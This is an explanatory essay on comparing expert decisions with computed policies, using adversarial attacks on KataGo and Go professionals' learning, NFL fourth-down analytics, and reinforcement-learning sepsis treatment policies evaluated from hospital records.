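If KataGo's weakness comes from seeing too few positions with ring-shaped groups in training, adding more should fix it. Its developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from such positions, and later a few tenths of a percent. The new networks defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against these networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

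| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

In a different attack, the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

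Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In the first, an attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% at 512 visits. People find the successful attacks very similar and about equally easy to stop. The defender apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning to handle rings in general.

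The other defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a *transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. The new program played at a professional level but was still vulnerable to cyclic attacks. The network design is therefore an unlikely cause, and self-play is the main remaining candidate. A program that plays only copies of itself may rarely encounter a ring of stones that an opponent is trying to capture.

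In summer 2026, KataGo moved to transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that analysis is much stronger, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. The tests by Tseng and colleagues predate these networks, so the current version may be more robust. But neither greater strength nor a transformer removed the weakness before, so it would be unwise to assume that it has gone.

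Few ordinary games involve a deliberate cyclic attack, which limits how much KataGo's weakness to such attacks affects its grading. In the driving example, ambulances could make up most of the disputed states only because the agent and the driver seldom disagreed. But professional Go players choose a different move from KataGo's top-ranked one about 60% of the time in the opening. At that rate, 10,000 moves would produce about 6,000 disagreements, and if ring-shaped groups came up in one position in a thousand, they could account for at most 10 of them. They would make up a larger share of the biggest value gaps, however, because a wrong evaluation of a large group can change the estimated result of the whole game.

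The grading program can also be wrong in less dramatic ways. A 2026 update to KataGo's reference books for the small 9 × 9 board left most of the main lines unchanged, but *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) notes that some evaluations of other variations had changed considerably since 2024. A move that the old book marked down could be right according to the new one. *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for cheating by AI agents, includes 20 Go positions that its designers checked with repeated engine searches. They call this "finite-search validation, not a proof of unique winning play", a description that also fits KataGo's grades in general.

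### What professionals learned from the programs

Despite these failures, there is good evidence that many disagreements with Go programs have been human errors. After the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, professionals began to study with programs, and their play changed.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) graded more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made in the first 60 moves of games between 1950 and 2021. For each move, KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations, and the researchers compared the win rate of the player's choice with that of KataGo's best move. The quality of human play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

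Memorising the programs' usual openings can't fully explain this improvement. Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement when they looked only at human moves that differed from KataGo's. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by then almost no game still follows a previously recorded sequence. Replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations improved too.

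Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. Before the programs arrived, the first new move in a game scored about 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves. Afterwards it scored about 0.09 points lower. Professionals had apparently become much better at judging unfamiliar moves.

The weakness in this evidence is that KataGo, itself a product of the new methods, is also used to measure the improvement. If players had merely learned to choose the kinds of moves that programs like KataGo rate highly, their scores would have risen whether or not those ratings were correct. Looking at moves that differ from KataGo's choice doesn't remove the problem, because KataGo still grades them.

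Other evidence reduces this concern. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has affected elite players, describes a natural experiment: Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This is evidence that the programs caused the change, though it doesn't by itself show that the change made players more likely to win.

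Game results provide a more independent test, because winning margins on the board don't depend on KataGo's evaluations. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 18 points. In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the professional Park Jung-sang comments that even three stones would have been difficult if humans had not spent ten years training with AI. The result fits the view that players had learned something real from AI, but three games are a small sample, and Park's comment is one expert's opinion about a hypothetical match. Shin himself said he could not be confident of consistently beating KataGo at this handicap.

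Learning from a program can also lead people into positions they find hard to play. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) used KataGo to measure how strongly the fates of different parts of the board depend on one another. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, this interdependence began to rise after 2008 and peaked in the years after AlphaGo's victory. Professionals now leave more fights unresolved, as the programs do. But in balanced positions, human error rates still climb through the late middlegame, while those of the engines in the study stay low. A complicated move may be best for KataGo because KataGo will handle the complications. A professional who prefers a simpler move might be making an error, or allowing for mistakes that both players are likely to make later.

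In the first game of the 2026 match, KataGo's second move was so unusual that Shin Jin-seo thought it might have lost the program about a point. He also said that it made a month of preparation useless, as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, and he lost the game. In the second game, Shin started a fight by cutting through a large group of KataGo's stones, although the program calculated a lower win probability for this than for a quieter alternative. He won by 4.5 points. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he had checked the clock first and would not have made the cut if he had been short of time.

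## American football: coaches against a computed fourth-down policy

The rules alone determine what a position is worth in chess, but in American football it also depends on how well people run, throw and tackle. Analysts therefore have to estimate it by fitting a statistical model to records of past games, and this model serves as the simulator. Football is still a good place to test the shared-goal assumption, because a coach's official goal, winning the game, is unusually clear.

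The team with the ball gets four attempts, called downs, to move it ten yards forward. If it succeeds, it gets four more. If it is still short after the fourth, the other team takes over where the play ended. Before the fourth down, the coach therefore chooses among three options. The team can *go for it*, running an ordinary play to gain the missing yards. It can *punt*, kicking the ball far down the field so that the opponent starts from a worse place. If it is close enough, it can try a *field goal*, a kick between two posts for three points. A team scores a *touchdown* by carrying the ball over the opponent's goal line or catching it there, which is worth about seven points including the extra kick that follows. "Fourth and 3" means fourth down with three yards to gain.

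### What each position is worth

In *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006), the economist David Romer used fourth-down decisions to test whether organisations under intense competition make the best decisions available to them. Using play-by-play records of 732 National Football League (NFL) games from 1998 to 2000, he studied the first quarters, when the score and the clock have little effect on what a team should do.

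Romer valued 101 situations: a first down on each of the 99 yard lines and two kinds of kickoff, the kick that restarts play after a score. A situation's value V is the number of points by which the team with the ball will outscore an equally good opponent from then on, on average. It satisfies

V(now) = average of [net points before the next situation ± V(next situation)],

with a plus if the same team has the ball next and a minus if the opponent does. The unknown values appear on both sides, but one can find them by repetition. Set every value to zero, work out the right-hand side from what happened in the recorded games, use the results as the new values, and continue until they stop changing. This is a form of dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it.

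A first down on a team's own 1-yard line is worth an estimated −1.6 points, because the opponent is more likely to score next. The value reaches zero at about the 15-yard line, then rises by roughly a point every 18 yards. Receiving a kickoff is worth 0.6 points. Since the scoring team has to kick off, a field goal is worth 2.4 points rather than 3, and a touchdown 6.4 rather than 7.

These values reflect how average teams played afterward, so assuming that a team's later play will match them is much safer than making the same assumption with a chess tablebase, which assumes perfect play. A particular team may still be better or worse than average.

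Teams went for it on fourth down so rarely that Romer could not estimate the value of doing so from those plays. He instead used 4,733 third-down plays and calculated what each result would have been worth on fourth down.

### Two yards from the goal line

Suppose a team has a fourth down on the opponent's 2-yard line. A field goal is almost certain to succeed and is worth 2.4 points. A touchdown attempt succeeds about 45% of the time. If it fails, the opponent has to start two yards from its own goal line, which is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. Going for it is then worth

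0.45 × 6.4 + 0.55 × 1.5 ≈ 3.7 points.

Going for it is worth 1.3 points more than kicking. Romer estimates that each point early in the game raises the chance of winning by about 2.3 percentage points, so kicking lowers it by about 3 percentage points, a lot for a single play. Going for it would be the better choice even if it succeeded only 19% of the time. Teams were in this position nine times in the sample and kicked every time.

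Elsewhere on the field, the model recommends going for it in a team's own half with less than about four yards to gain. The limit rises to almost ten yards around the opponent's 33-yard line, where a field goal is doubtful and a punt gains little ground. From the opponent's 5-yard line onwards, the model always recommends going for it. Coaches' actual decisions were very different from these recommendations.

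| Better choice according to the model | Fourth downs | Teams kicked | Teams went for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick | 1,604 | 1,595 | 9 |
| Go for it | 1,068 | 959 | 109 |

Coaches kicked in 959 of the 968 disagreements. Hasty or careless mistakes would have gone in both directions, so they cannot explain much of this pattern. Most of the gaps between the coach's choice and the model's were small, and the average was 0.35 points. Romer estimates that a team following the model for whole games would win about one extra game every three seasons.

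### Could the coaches have known better?

A team that needs only a field goal to win should not gamble on a touchdown, so a policy that maximises points could wrongly count some of the coaches' choices as errors. To find out how much early points raise a team's chance of winning, Romer built 26,718 artificial final scores by adding together the half-time scores of pairs of games with similar betting odds. This removed the effect of late tactics, such as running down the clock to protect a one-point lead. Three extra points raised the chance of winning by 6.8 percentage points and seven raised it by 16.2, which is 2.4 times as much. Since seven is only 2.33 times three, valuing all points equally does not exaggerate the case for touchdowns.

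Teams that were behind had even less reason for caution, because they needed to take risks. Romer looked at 3,065 later fourth downs in which a team trailed by at least four points but not hopelessly. According to the first-quarter model, going for it was the better choice on 1,147 of them, and teams went for it on 596 of those.

Coaches also know things that are missing from the model, such as an injury or a strong wind. Romer's answer is that such knowledge should vary from play to play. In their own half, teams went for it on only 7 of the 512 fourth downs where the model favoured it. For private knowledge to justify that, coaches would have to know that their chances were worse than average almost every time, and far better on the few remaining occasions. The attempts they did make should then have gone exceptionally well. In a larger sample of 1,338 attempts from all four quarters, the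 results were almost exactly what third-down plays predicted. This test is useful because it uses outcomes, but it isn't conclusive. Desperate teams also go for it, and their poor prospects could hide the good judgement of others. Romer adjusted for the score and the betting odds, which changed the result very little.

Romer also considered whether a failed attempt might demoralise a team. He checked what followed 636 very bad plays and 628 touchdowns, and found no sign that either affected the team's later results.

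The records give the distance to gain in whole yards, but a coach can see whether it is an inch or a yard. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023), a review of this research, reports Michael Lopez's finding that earlier work may have overstated how conservative coaches were because it lacked this detail, although they were still too conservative.

Romer's figures suggest why rounding the distance doesn't overturn the overall conclusion. On fourth and 1 between the opponent's 35- and 40-yard lines, going for it is the better choice if it succeeds more than 39% of the time. The average success rate is 64% with one yard to gain and still 44% with five, so a coach who can see that "one yard" is actually almost two still has good enough odds to go for it. Rounding matters more in closer decisions, where a few percentage points can reverse the recommendation.

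### A goal that would make the coaches right

The coaches' goals might justify the kicks even if their information doesn't. On that same fourth and 1, Romer puts the chance of winning after a punt at 51%. Going for it leads to a 57% chance if it succeeds and 47% if it fails, or about 53% overall. To be indifferent between punting and going for it, a coach would have to weigh a fall in the chance of winning about three times as heavily as an equal rise. A coach who hates losing a lead might do that, as might one who expects more blame for a failed gamble than credit for a successful one.

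Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a method in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*. They assume the coaches' decisions are optimal and look for the goal that would make them so, an approach called inverse optimisation. The candidate goals differ in how much weight they give to bad outcomes.

Suppose that going for it leads to a position worth +3 points 60% of the time and −2 points otherwise, and that a punt always leads to a position worth 0. Going for it averages +1, so a coach who maximises the average goes for it. Another coach might compare the options by their 30th percentile, the value that results fall at or below 30% of the time. That is −2 for going for it and 0 for the punt, so this coach punts. Coaches who use a low percentile are cautious, and those who use a high one favour risk.

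For NFL games from 2014 to 2022, Sandholtz and colleagues calculated the best decision in each situation at every percentile, then chose the percentile whose decisions differed least often from the coaches'. They did this separately for each half of the field. The coaches' choices generally matched low percentiles, especially in their own half. Coaches took more risks in the opponent's half. They also took more risks in the fourth quarter when they were likely to lose, and there their choices came closer to those that maximise the chance of winning.

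On this reading, the value gaps that Romer counted as departures from maximizing the chance of winning are evidence that coaches have a cautious goal. But the method assumes that coaches don't make mistakes, so it could hardly have reached another conclusion. A formal proof shows that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from their errors, so support for a cautious goal has to come from something other than the coaches' behaviour.

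A check in the same study shows that the method can find a preference that isn't there. Sandholtz and colleagues also applied it to the recommendations of the 4th Down Bot, a public program by the analyst Ben Baldwin that always maximises the estimated chance of winning. Although the bot's goal is the same everywhere on the field, the method inferred that it was more tolerant of risk in the opponent's half, as it had for coaches. The researchers were surprised, and suggest that the data may be partly responsible, since better teams reach the opponent's half more often and are more willing to go for it. Some of the difference they found in coaches between the two halves of the field may have the same cause. The comparison between coaches and the bot is more reliable because both were analysed in the same way, and it showed that coaches were more cautious in nearly every situation.

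The data also constrain the inferred goal only loosely. In the example above, every percentile up to the 40th leads to a punt, so one punt cannot show whether a coach is mildly or extremely cautious. When the researchers divided the field into three or more regions with separate percentiles, many different divisions explained the decisions equally well.

Punting to avoid criticism may help a coach's career but hurt the team, so even correctly identifying the coach's goal might not excuse the decision. An owner who wants to win would still have reason to call it a bad one. Fans might disagree if they also prefer to avoid a painful collapse, and Romer notes that the punt could then even be good for profits.

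### How many recommendations are too close to call

Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023), in *Analytics, have some humility*, keep winning as the goal, which Sandholtz and colleagues question, but doubt the estimates of the chance of winning. Modern models estimate that chance directly from the score, time left, ball position and other features. Brill and colleagues' data contain 229,635 first-down plays, but these come from only 4,101 games, and all the plays in a game share one result. They estimate that the data carry about half as much information as the number of plays suggests.

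To find out how far the recommendations depend on which games happened to be in the data, they used *bootstrapping*, a method that creates alternative data sets from the original one:

1. Draw games at random from the record, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some games appear several times and others not at all. Within each game, draw the drives (a team's spells with the ball) in the same way.
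2. Fit the full fourth-down model again to this altered history.
3. Repeat until there are 101 models.
4. For each fourth down, count how many of the models agree with the original recommendation.

Drawing whole games and drives, instead of single plays, preserves much of the dependence between plays that share a result.

In a 2023 game, the New England Patriots trailed the Indianapolis Colts by four points in the third quarter and faced fourth and 3 on the Colts' 17-yard line. Baldwin's program rated going for it a "strong" choice, with a chance of winning 3.6 percentage points higher than for a field goal. Brill and colleagues' model gives the attempt a 48% chance of success, with a 49.9% chance of winning the game if it succeeds and 32.5% if it fails. The overall chance of winning is therefore 40.8%, compared with 39.7% for a field goal. The two options would be equal if the chance of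 gaining the three yards were 41%.

Of the 101 models, 44% preferred the field goal, and the 90% interval for the benefit of going for it ran from −4 to +5 percentage points. A typical coach would kick here about 85% of the time. The value-gap rule with a low threshold would classify kicking as a widespread error, but the data aren't enough to establish that it is one.

Brill and colleagues call a recommendation "confident" if at least 83% of the models agree with it, and "uncertain" if fewer than 67% do. Recommendations were confident for 48% of all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022 and uncertain for 27%. The size of the gap is an imperfect guide to whether a recommendation is confident. Nearly all recommendations with gaps above 4 percentage points were confident, but so were about a fifth of those with gaps below 1 point. In one game, the models mostly agreed that the Baltimore Ravens should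 punt, even though punting was better by only 1.3 points. Judging decisions by a single threshold for the whole field would therefore miss some clear errors and count some reasonable choices as errors.

Brill and colleagues argue that nobody should fault a coach for going against an uncertain recommendation. But coaches still leaned towards kicking when the recommendation was confident, following 91% of recommendations to kick and only 49% of recommendations to go for it. Uncertainty in the estimates therefore excuses many individual decisions but does not explain the overall preference for kicking.

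The true uncertainty is also larger than these figures indicate, as the researchers acknowledge. All 101 models lack the same features, such as the play that the coach has in mind. The Philadelphia Eagles had a short-yardage play, the "tush push", that succeeded much more often than the league average. An Eagles coach who went for it against a model's recommendation could have been right because of this play, and no amount of resampling would reveal that.

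### What coaches did next

Romer proposed using coaches' later behaviour to test why they kicked. If they disliked risking their chance of winning, their behaviour would stay the same. If they had misjudged the odds, experience, better data and published analysis would gradually move them towards the choices that win games.

For a long time, little happened. Then attempts rose sharply, as figures from Fox Sports show.

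| Season | Fourth-down attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 463 | 48% |
| 2004 | 456 | 48% |
| 2014 | 451 | 46% |
| 2024 | 766 | 57% |

Fourth-down attempts per game rose by 60% between 2014 and 2024. In 2017, teams went for it on fourth and 1 less than half the time. Early in the 2020 season, they did so 69% of the time (ProFootballTalk, *fourth down conversions way up this year*, 2020). The 2025 season, the latest complete one, set another record. With a week left to play, teams had converted 462 of 837 attempts, or 55% (Fox Sports, *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025*). They were punting 3.5 times a game, the lowest average in NFL history (NBC Sports, *Punts are at an all-time low*).

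The best policy has changed as well. CBS Sports' *Return of the feature back* (2026) notes that kickoff rules introduced in 2024 have improved teams' starting positions, and that successful field goals from 50 yards or more have become far more common. Both changes help explain why punts have declined. But better kickers make field goals more attractive, which should have reduced fourth-down attempts near the edge of kicking range. The growth in attempts also began years before the new kickoff rules, so neither change can be its main cause.

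The success rate also rose, but this is harder to interpret. The rise fits the view that coaches had been passing up good chances, because if they had already been taking them all, extra attempts should have lowered the rate. But offences may have improved, and more of the attempts may now be short. A team that used to go for it mainly when desperate, with many yards to gain, would raise its success rate just by adding attempts at fourth and 1.

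On Romer's test, the change counts against a fixed dislike of risk, but it doesn't rule out a goal that stayed the same while the incentives around it changed. Fox Sports dates the start of the change to 2017, when aggressive fourth-down decisions helped Philadelphia win the Super Bowl, the league championship. That was more than a decade after Romer's paper came out. Coaches may have learned from Philadelphia's success that the odds were better than they had thought, or they may have already known the odds and found a failed attempt easier to defend once a champion had played that way. Sandholtz and colleagues find that tolerance for risk rose between 2014 and 2022, but under their method, learning would also appear as a rise in risk tolerance.

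Coaches who follow a model's advice will agree with it more often whether or not it is right, as with Go professionals who study with KataGo. Results on the field are better evidence that the earlier choices lost games. In clear cases such as fourth down on the 2-yard line, where the attempt succeeded more than twice as often as it needed to, it is hard to see the kicks as anything but mistakes if the goal was to win. In the many close cases, the later change in behaviour adds little evidence that the earlier choices were wrong.

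The old and new decisions are not enough to establish what the coaches got wrong. A record of what they believed at the time would help. A coach who punted on fourth and 1 because he put the chance of success at 30% had misjudged the odds, while one who punted despite putting it at 64% probably wanted something besides winning.

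## Septic shock: doctors against a policy learned from patient records

Researchers can build a simulator from hospital records, as they can from play-by-play records in football. But doctors choose treatments partly based on what they see at the bedside, much of which is never recorded. A policy learned from the records may therefore disagree with a doctor simply because the doctor had more information.

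Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, has become a standard test case. In septic shock, blood pressure also falls dangerously low. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors vary widely in how much of each they give and when.

### A simulator made from hospital records

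Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built the best-known example, the AI Clinician, from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They used 80% of the admissions to build the model:

1. They cut each patient's record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours, and described each step by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar patients. These groups are the states, along with two final ones, death and discharge.
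2. They divided the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions.
3. They counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action, and turned the counts into probabilities. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so the policy could choose only treatments that doctors had used fairly often.
4. They set the reward at +100 for a patient who was alive after 90 days and −100 for one who was not.
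5. They started with a random policy, calculated the value of every action under it, switched to the best action in each state, and repeated this until nothing changed.

Suppose that in one state 80% of patients survive after a low dose and 90% after a high dose, and that survival is worth 100 and death −100. Ignoring later steps, the low dose is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 and the high dose is worth 80, so a doctor who gives the low dose appears to be making a mistake with a value gap of 20. That conclusion treats the whole difference in survival as an effect of the dose. If doctors gave the high dose mainly to patients who looked stronger, some or all of the gap would exist even if the dose had no effect.

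Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Medical world models*, a review of simulators learned from medical data, that clinical observations only partially measure a patient's state. Two patients who look quite different to a nurse can fall into the same group out of the 750, much as the ambulance and the big white car produced the same observation.

The shared-goal and correct-record assumptions can also fail here. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because the policy would have learned from those doctors' choices as if they were still trying to prolong life. They also acknowledge that the model sometimes had laboratory results before the doctors did. The database dates each result to when the blood sample was taken, but the doctor may have had to choose a dose before the result came back.

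### Estimating results from patients who were treated otherwise

Researchers cannot treat patients with an untested policy just to see how many survive, so they use *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates the policy's results from patients whom doctors treated using their own judgment. The AI Clinician's developers used a version called weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched the policy.

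Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, set out the calculation. Each patient's weight is

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ),

where π is the probability that the policy would choose the treatment the patient received at step t, and b is the estimated probability that doctors would choose it. If G is the patient's total reward, the policy's estimated value is the weighted average Σ wG / Σ w.

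For example, a policy might always give a drug that doctors give to only one in five patients in some state. Each patient who received it then gets a weight of 5, to also stand in for the four who did not. This is reasonable if the five patients were alike in every way that affects survival. Otherwise, the weights multiply the differences between them.

The weights also become very uneven over a long stay. If doctors agree with the policy 90% of the time at each step, about 15% of patients will have treatment that matches it throughout 18 four-hour steps. Over 72 hourly steps, only about one in 2,000 will. The *effective sample size*, (Σ w)² / Σ w², is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate. If one patient has a weight of 99 and 99 others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 4.

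Sun and Tang had about 2,750 patients in their test set. For their more stable group of policies, the effective sample size was between 26 and 50 with hourly data and between 306 and 341 with eight-hour data. They found that policies with very small effective samples had estimated survival close to 100%, and that the estimates fell as the effective samples grew. This looks like the winner's curse, because among many candidate policies, some will match a handful of patients who all happened to survive.

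### What the AI Clinician found

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of their model, chose the one with the best lower confidence limit, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. They estimated the value of the policy at 84.5 and the value of the doctors' actual treatment at 56.9. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time under the policy, compared with 17% under their doctors.

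The estimate for the policy is suspiciously high. Each step multiplies the final reward by 0.99, so a survivor with a full 72-hour record scores about 84, and only survivors with shorter records score more. An average of 84.5 therefore implies that almost every patient would have lived under the policy, whereas 16% of the group actually died in hospital.

The researchers also directly compared the doses patients received with those the policy recommended. Deaths were least common when the two were close, and became more common the further they differed in either direction. This seems to be strong evidence, because it is based on patients' actual outcomes, at hospitals that had no part in building the model.

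But a useless policy can produce the same pattern. Suppose 800 mildly ill patients receive no vasopressor and 5% of them die, while 200 severely ill patients receive a high dose and 40% of them die. If a policy never recommends a vasopressor, mortality is 5% among patients whose treatment matches it and 40% among the rest. The policy looks good because doctors depart from it only when a patient is very ill. Komorowski and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference in dose without adjusting for how ill the patients were, so the plot cannot rule out this explanation.

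Other researchers soon questioned the work. *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a 2019 critique, examined the treatments that the policy suggested for individual patients. Sun and Tang report that it also objected to the four-hour steps. After several such reviews, the developers published a longer account of their methods, *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Their original paper had already said that the system should be tested in clinical trials before anyone relied on it.

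### How long each step should be

The condition of a patient in septic shock can change substantially within four hours. Blood pressure might collapse in the first hour, prompt the doctor to raise the drug dose in the second, and recover in the third. If the record contains only the average pressure and the highest dose over the four hours, the patient would appear to have received a large dose for moderately low pressure. The doctor would appear to have overreacted because the record omits that the dose was raised after the collapse and before the recovery.

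Most later studies kept the four-hour step anyway. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays, using the same patients and methods for each. Policies that could change treatment every one or two hours were generally the best and most stable under one training method, but the pattern changed under another. The differences were small. On hourly data, the one-hour policy had an estimated survival rate of 95.8% (confidence interval 93.5% to 97.9%), while 94.1% of patients survived under their doctors' care. The interval includes the doctors' figure, so the test does not show that the policy was better.

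Shorter steps therefore describe the doctor's decision more accurately but leave fewer matching patients for evaluating the alternative. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) still uses the four-hour step but changes the reward. The researchers argue that a survival reward treats all survivors alike, although one may recover fully and another may leave hospital with lasting organ damage. They had a language model read each patient's discharge summary and grade the patient's course from 1 to 5, then trained a reward to reproduce the ranking. The resulting policy had about the same estimated mortality as policies trained on outcomes alone, but did better on measures of recovery, such as days without organ support. Whether a doctor's choice looks wrong could therefore depend on which reward is used.

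### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), a larger study by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), addressed the narrower decision of when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine. Guidelines recommend norepinephrine as the first vasopressor in septic shock and suggest adding vasopressin if blood pressure stays too low, but no randomised trial has established when to add it. The researchers trained a policy to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin in patients already receiving norepinephrine, for up to 120 hours after shock began.

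The study covered 14,453 patients. The researchers derived the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then tested it on another 628 from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 other hospitals. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, an organ-failure score from 0 to 24, and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

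In the 10,217 outside patients, the rule recommended vasopressin far more often than doctors gave it, and at an earlier stage of the illness.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ-failure score | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

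At least 5,698 of these patients never received a drug that the rule called for. If the rule were the standard of correct treatment, doctors would have made a mistake with more than half of their patients.

Kalimouttou and colleagues first compared the rule with the doctors using weighted importance sampling, and estimated that the rule earned 31 more points of reward (confidence interval 15 to 52). For the 628 California test patients alone, the interval ran from −48 to 129, so the result did not show whether the rule or the doctors did better.

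For each hour, they recorded whether the doctor's action agreed with the rule, then compared the odds of death when it did and when it did not. They gave more weight to treatments that were unusual for a patient in that recorded condition, to balance the recorded differences between the groups. Agreement was associated with lower odds of death (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). For a group with 40% mortality, about the average here, 19% lower odds would mean a mortality of about 35%.

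Agreement with the learned rule also went with much lower odds of needing a kidney machine (odds ratio 0.47), but the odds of needing a ventilator were no different. Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin whenever lactate exceeds 4, did worse than the doctors' actual practice, so not just any fixed rule would have produced the learned rule's result.

### A bedside sign that nobody records

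An invented example shows how a missing feature could produce such a result. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but 300 of them have cold, mottled fingers, a sign that little blood is reaching their hands. A drug that narrows the blood vessels lowers mortality from 30% to 20% in patients without the sign, but raises it from 50% to 60% in patients with it. Doctors check patients' hands and act on what they see nine times in ten, but nobody records the sign.

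| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sign | 630 | 126 | 70 | 21 |
| With the sign | 30 | 18 | 270 | 135 |
| All patients, as recorded | 660 | 144 | 340 | 156 |

In the patient records, 22% of patients died with the drug and 46% without it. A policy learned from these figures would give the drug to everyone and treat all 340 decisions to withhold it as errors, although doctors were right in 270 of them (79%). As with the ambulances, a higher threshold would not help, because the value gap is the same 48 points for all 340 patients.

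Off-policy evaluation has the same flaw, because it takes the mortality among patients who received the drug, 22%, as its estimate for a policy of treating everyone. If doctors treated everyone, 32% would die, compared with 30% under their current practice. The evaluation would therefore predict 82 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients from a change that would cause 20 more. Records from a million such patients would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

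Unrecorded information can also make a drug look worse than it is. Doctors often add vasopressin because a patient is deteriorating, perhaps in ways that the hourly measurements miss. If this was the main influence in OVISS, the rule's real benefit could be greater than the estimate. But doctors may also withhold vasopressin from patients who seem certain to die or who have declined further treatment, which would make the drug look better than it is. Researchers cannot tell from the records alone which influence was stronger.

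### How much hidden information could explain the result

Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on the source of each infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, for instance by draining an abscess. They use an *E-value* to express how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. If R is the apparent risk ratio, inverted if necessary so that it is above 1, the E-value is

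R + √(R(R − 1)).

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio reasonably approximates the risk ratio. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, so R is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and the E-value is 1.46, which matches the reported figure. A hidden factor could explain the whole result if, among patients with similar records, it multiplied both the risk of death and the chance of disagreement with the rule by 1.46. Multiplying both by about 1.27 would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect.

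Those requirements are modest. In the invented example, the sign makes doctors nine times as likely to withhold the drug and multiplies the risk of death by at least 1.67. A real bedside observation could plausibly have smaller effects that still exceed 1.46.

The researchers also ran two checks that should show no effect if the method is sound, and neither showed one. The first tested whether agreement with the rule predicted deaths in odd-numbered time blocks rather than even-numbered ones. But very ill patients are no more likely to die in an odd block than an even one, so this check would pass even if severity explained the entire finding. The second tested a policy of starting vasopressin in every patient two hours after the onset of shock, which had an odds ratio of 1.10 (interval 0.94 to 1.30).

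The main result was sensitive to some of the study's design choices. When the researchers gave distant rewards less weight by lowering the discount from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and the interval included 1. With two-hour steps, or with equal weights on every part of the reward, the association with mortality was no longer statistically significant. If early vasopressin had a large effect, the result should not depend much on whether the steps last one hour or two, although a rule with coarser steps might also be a worse rule.

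Kalimouttou and colleagues conclude that the rule was associated with lower mortality and that it should be tested in randomised trials before clinical use. They acknowledge that confounding, meaning differences between the groups other than treatment, may have hidden the true effect. They also suggest that doctors who start vasopressin early may be watching their patients more closely.

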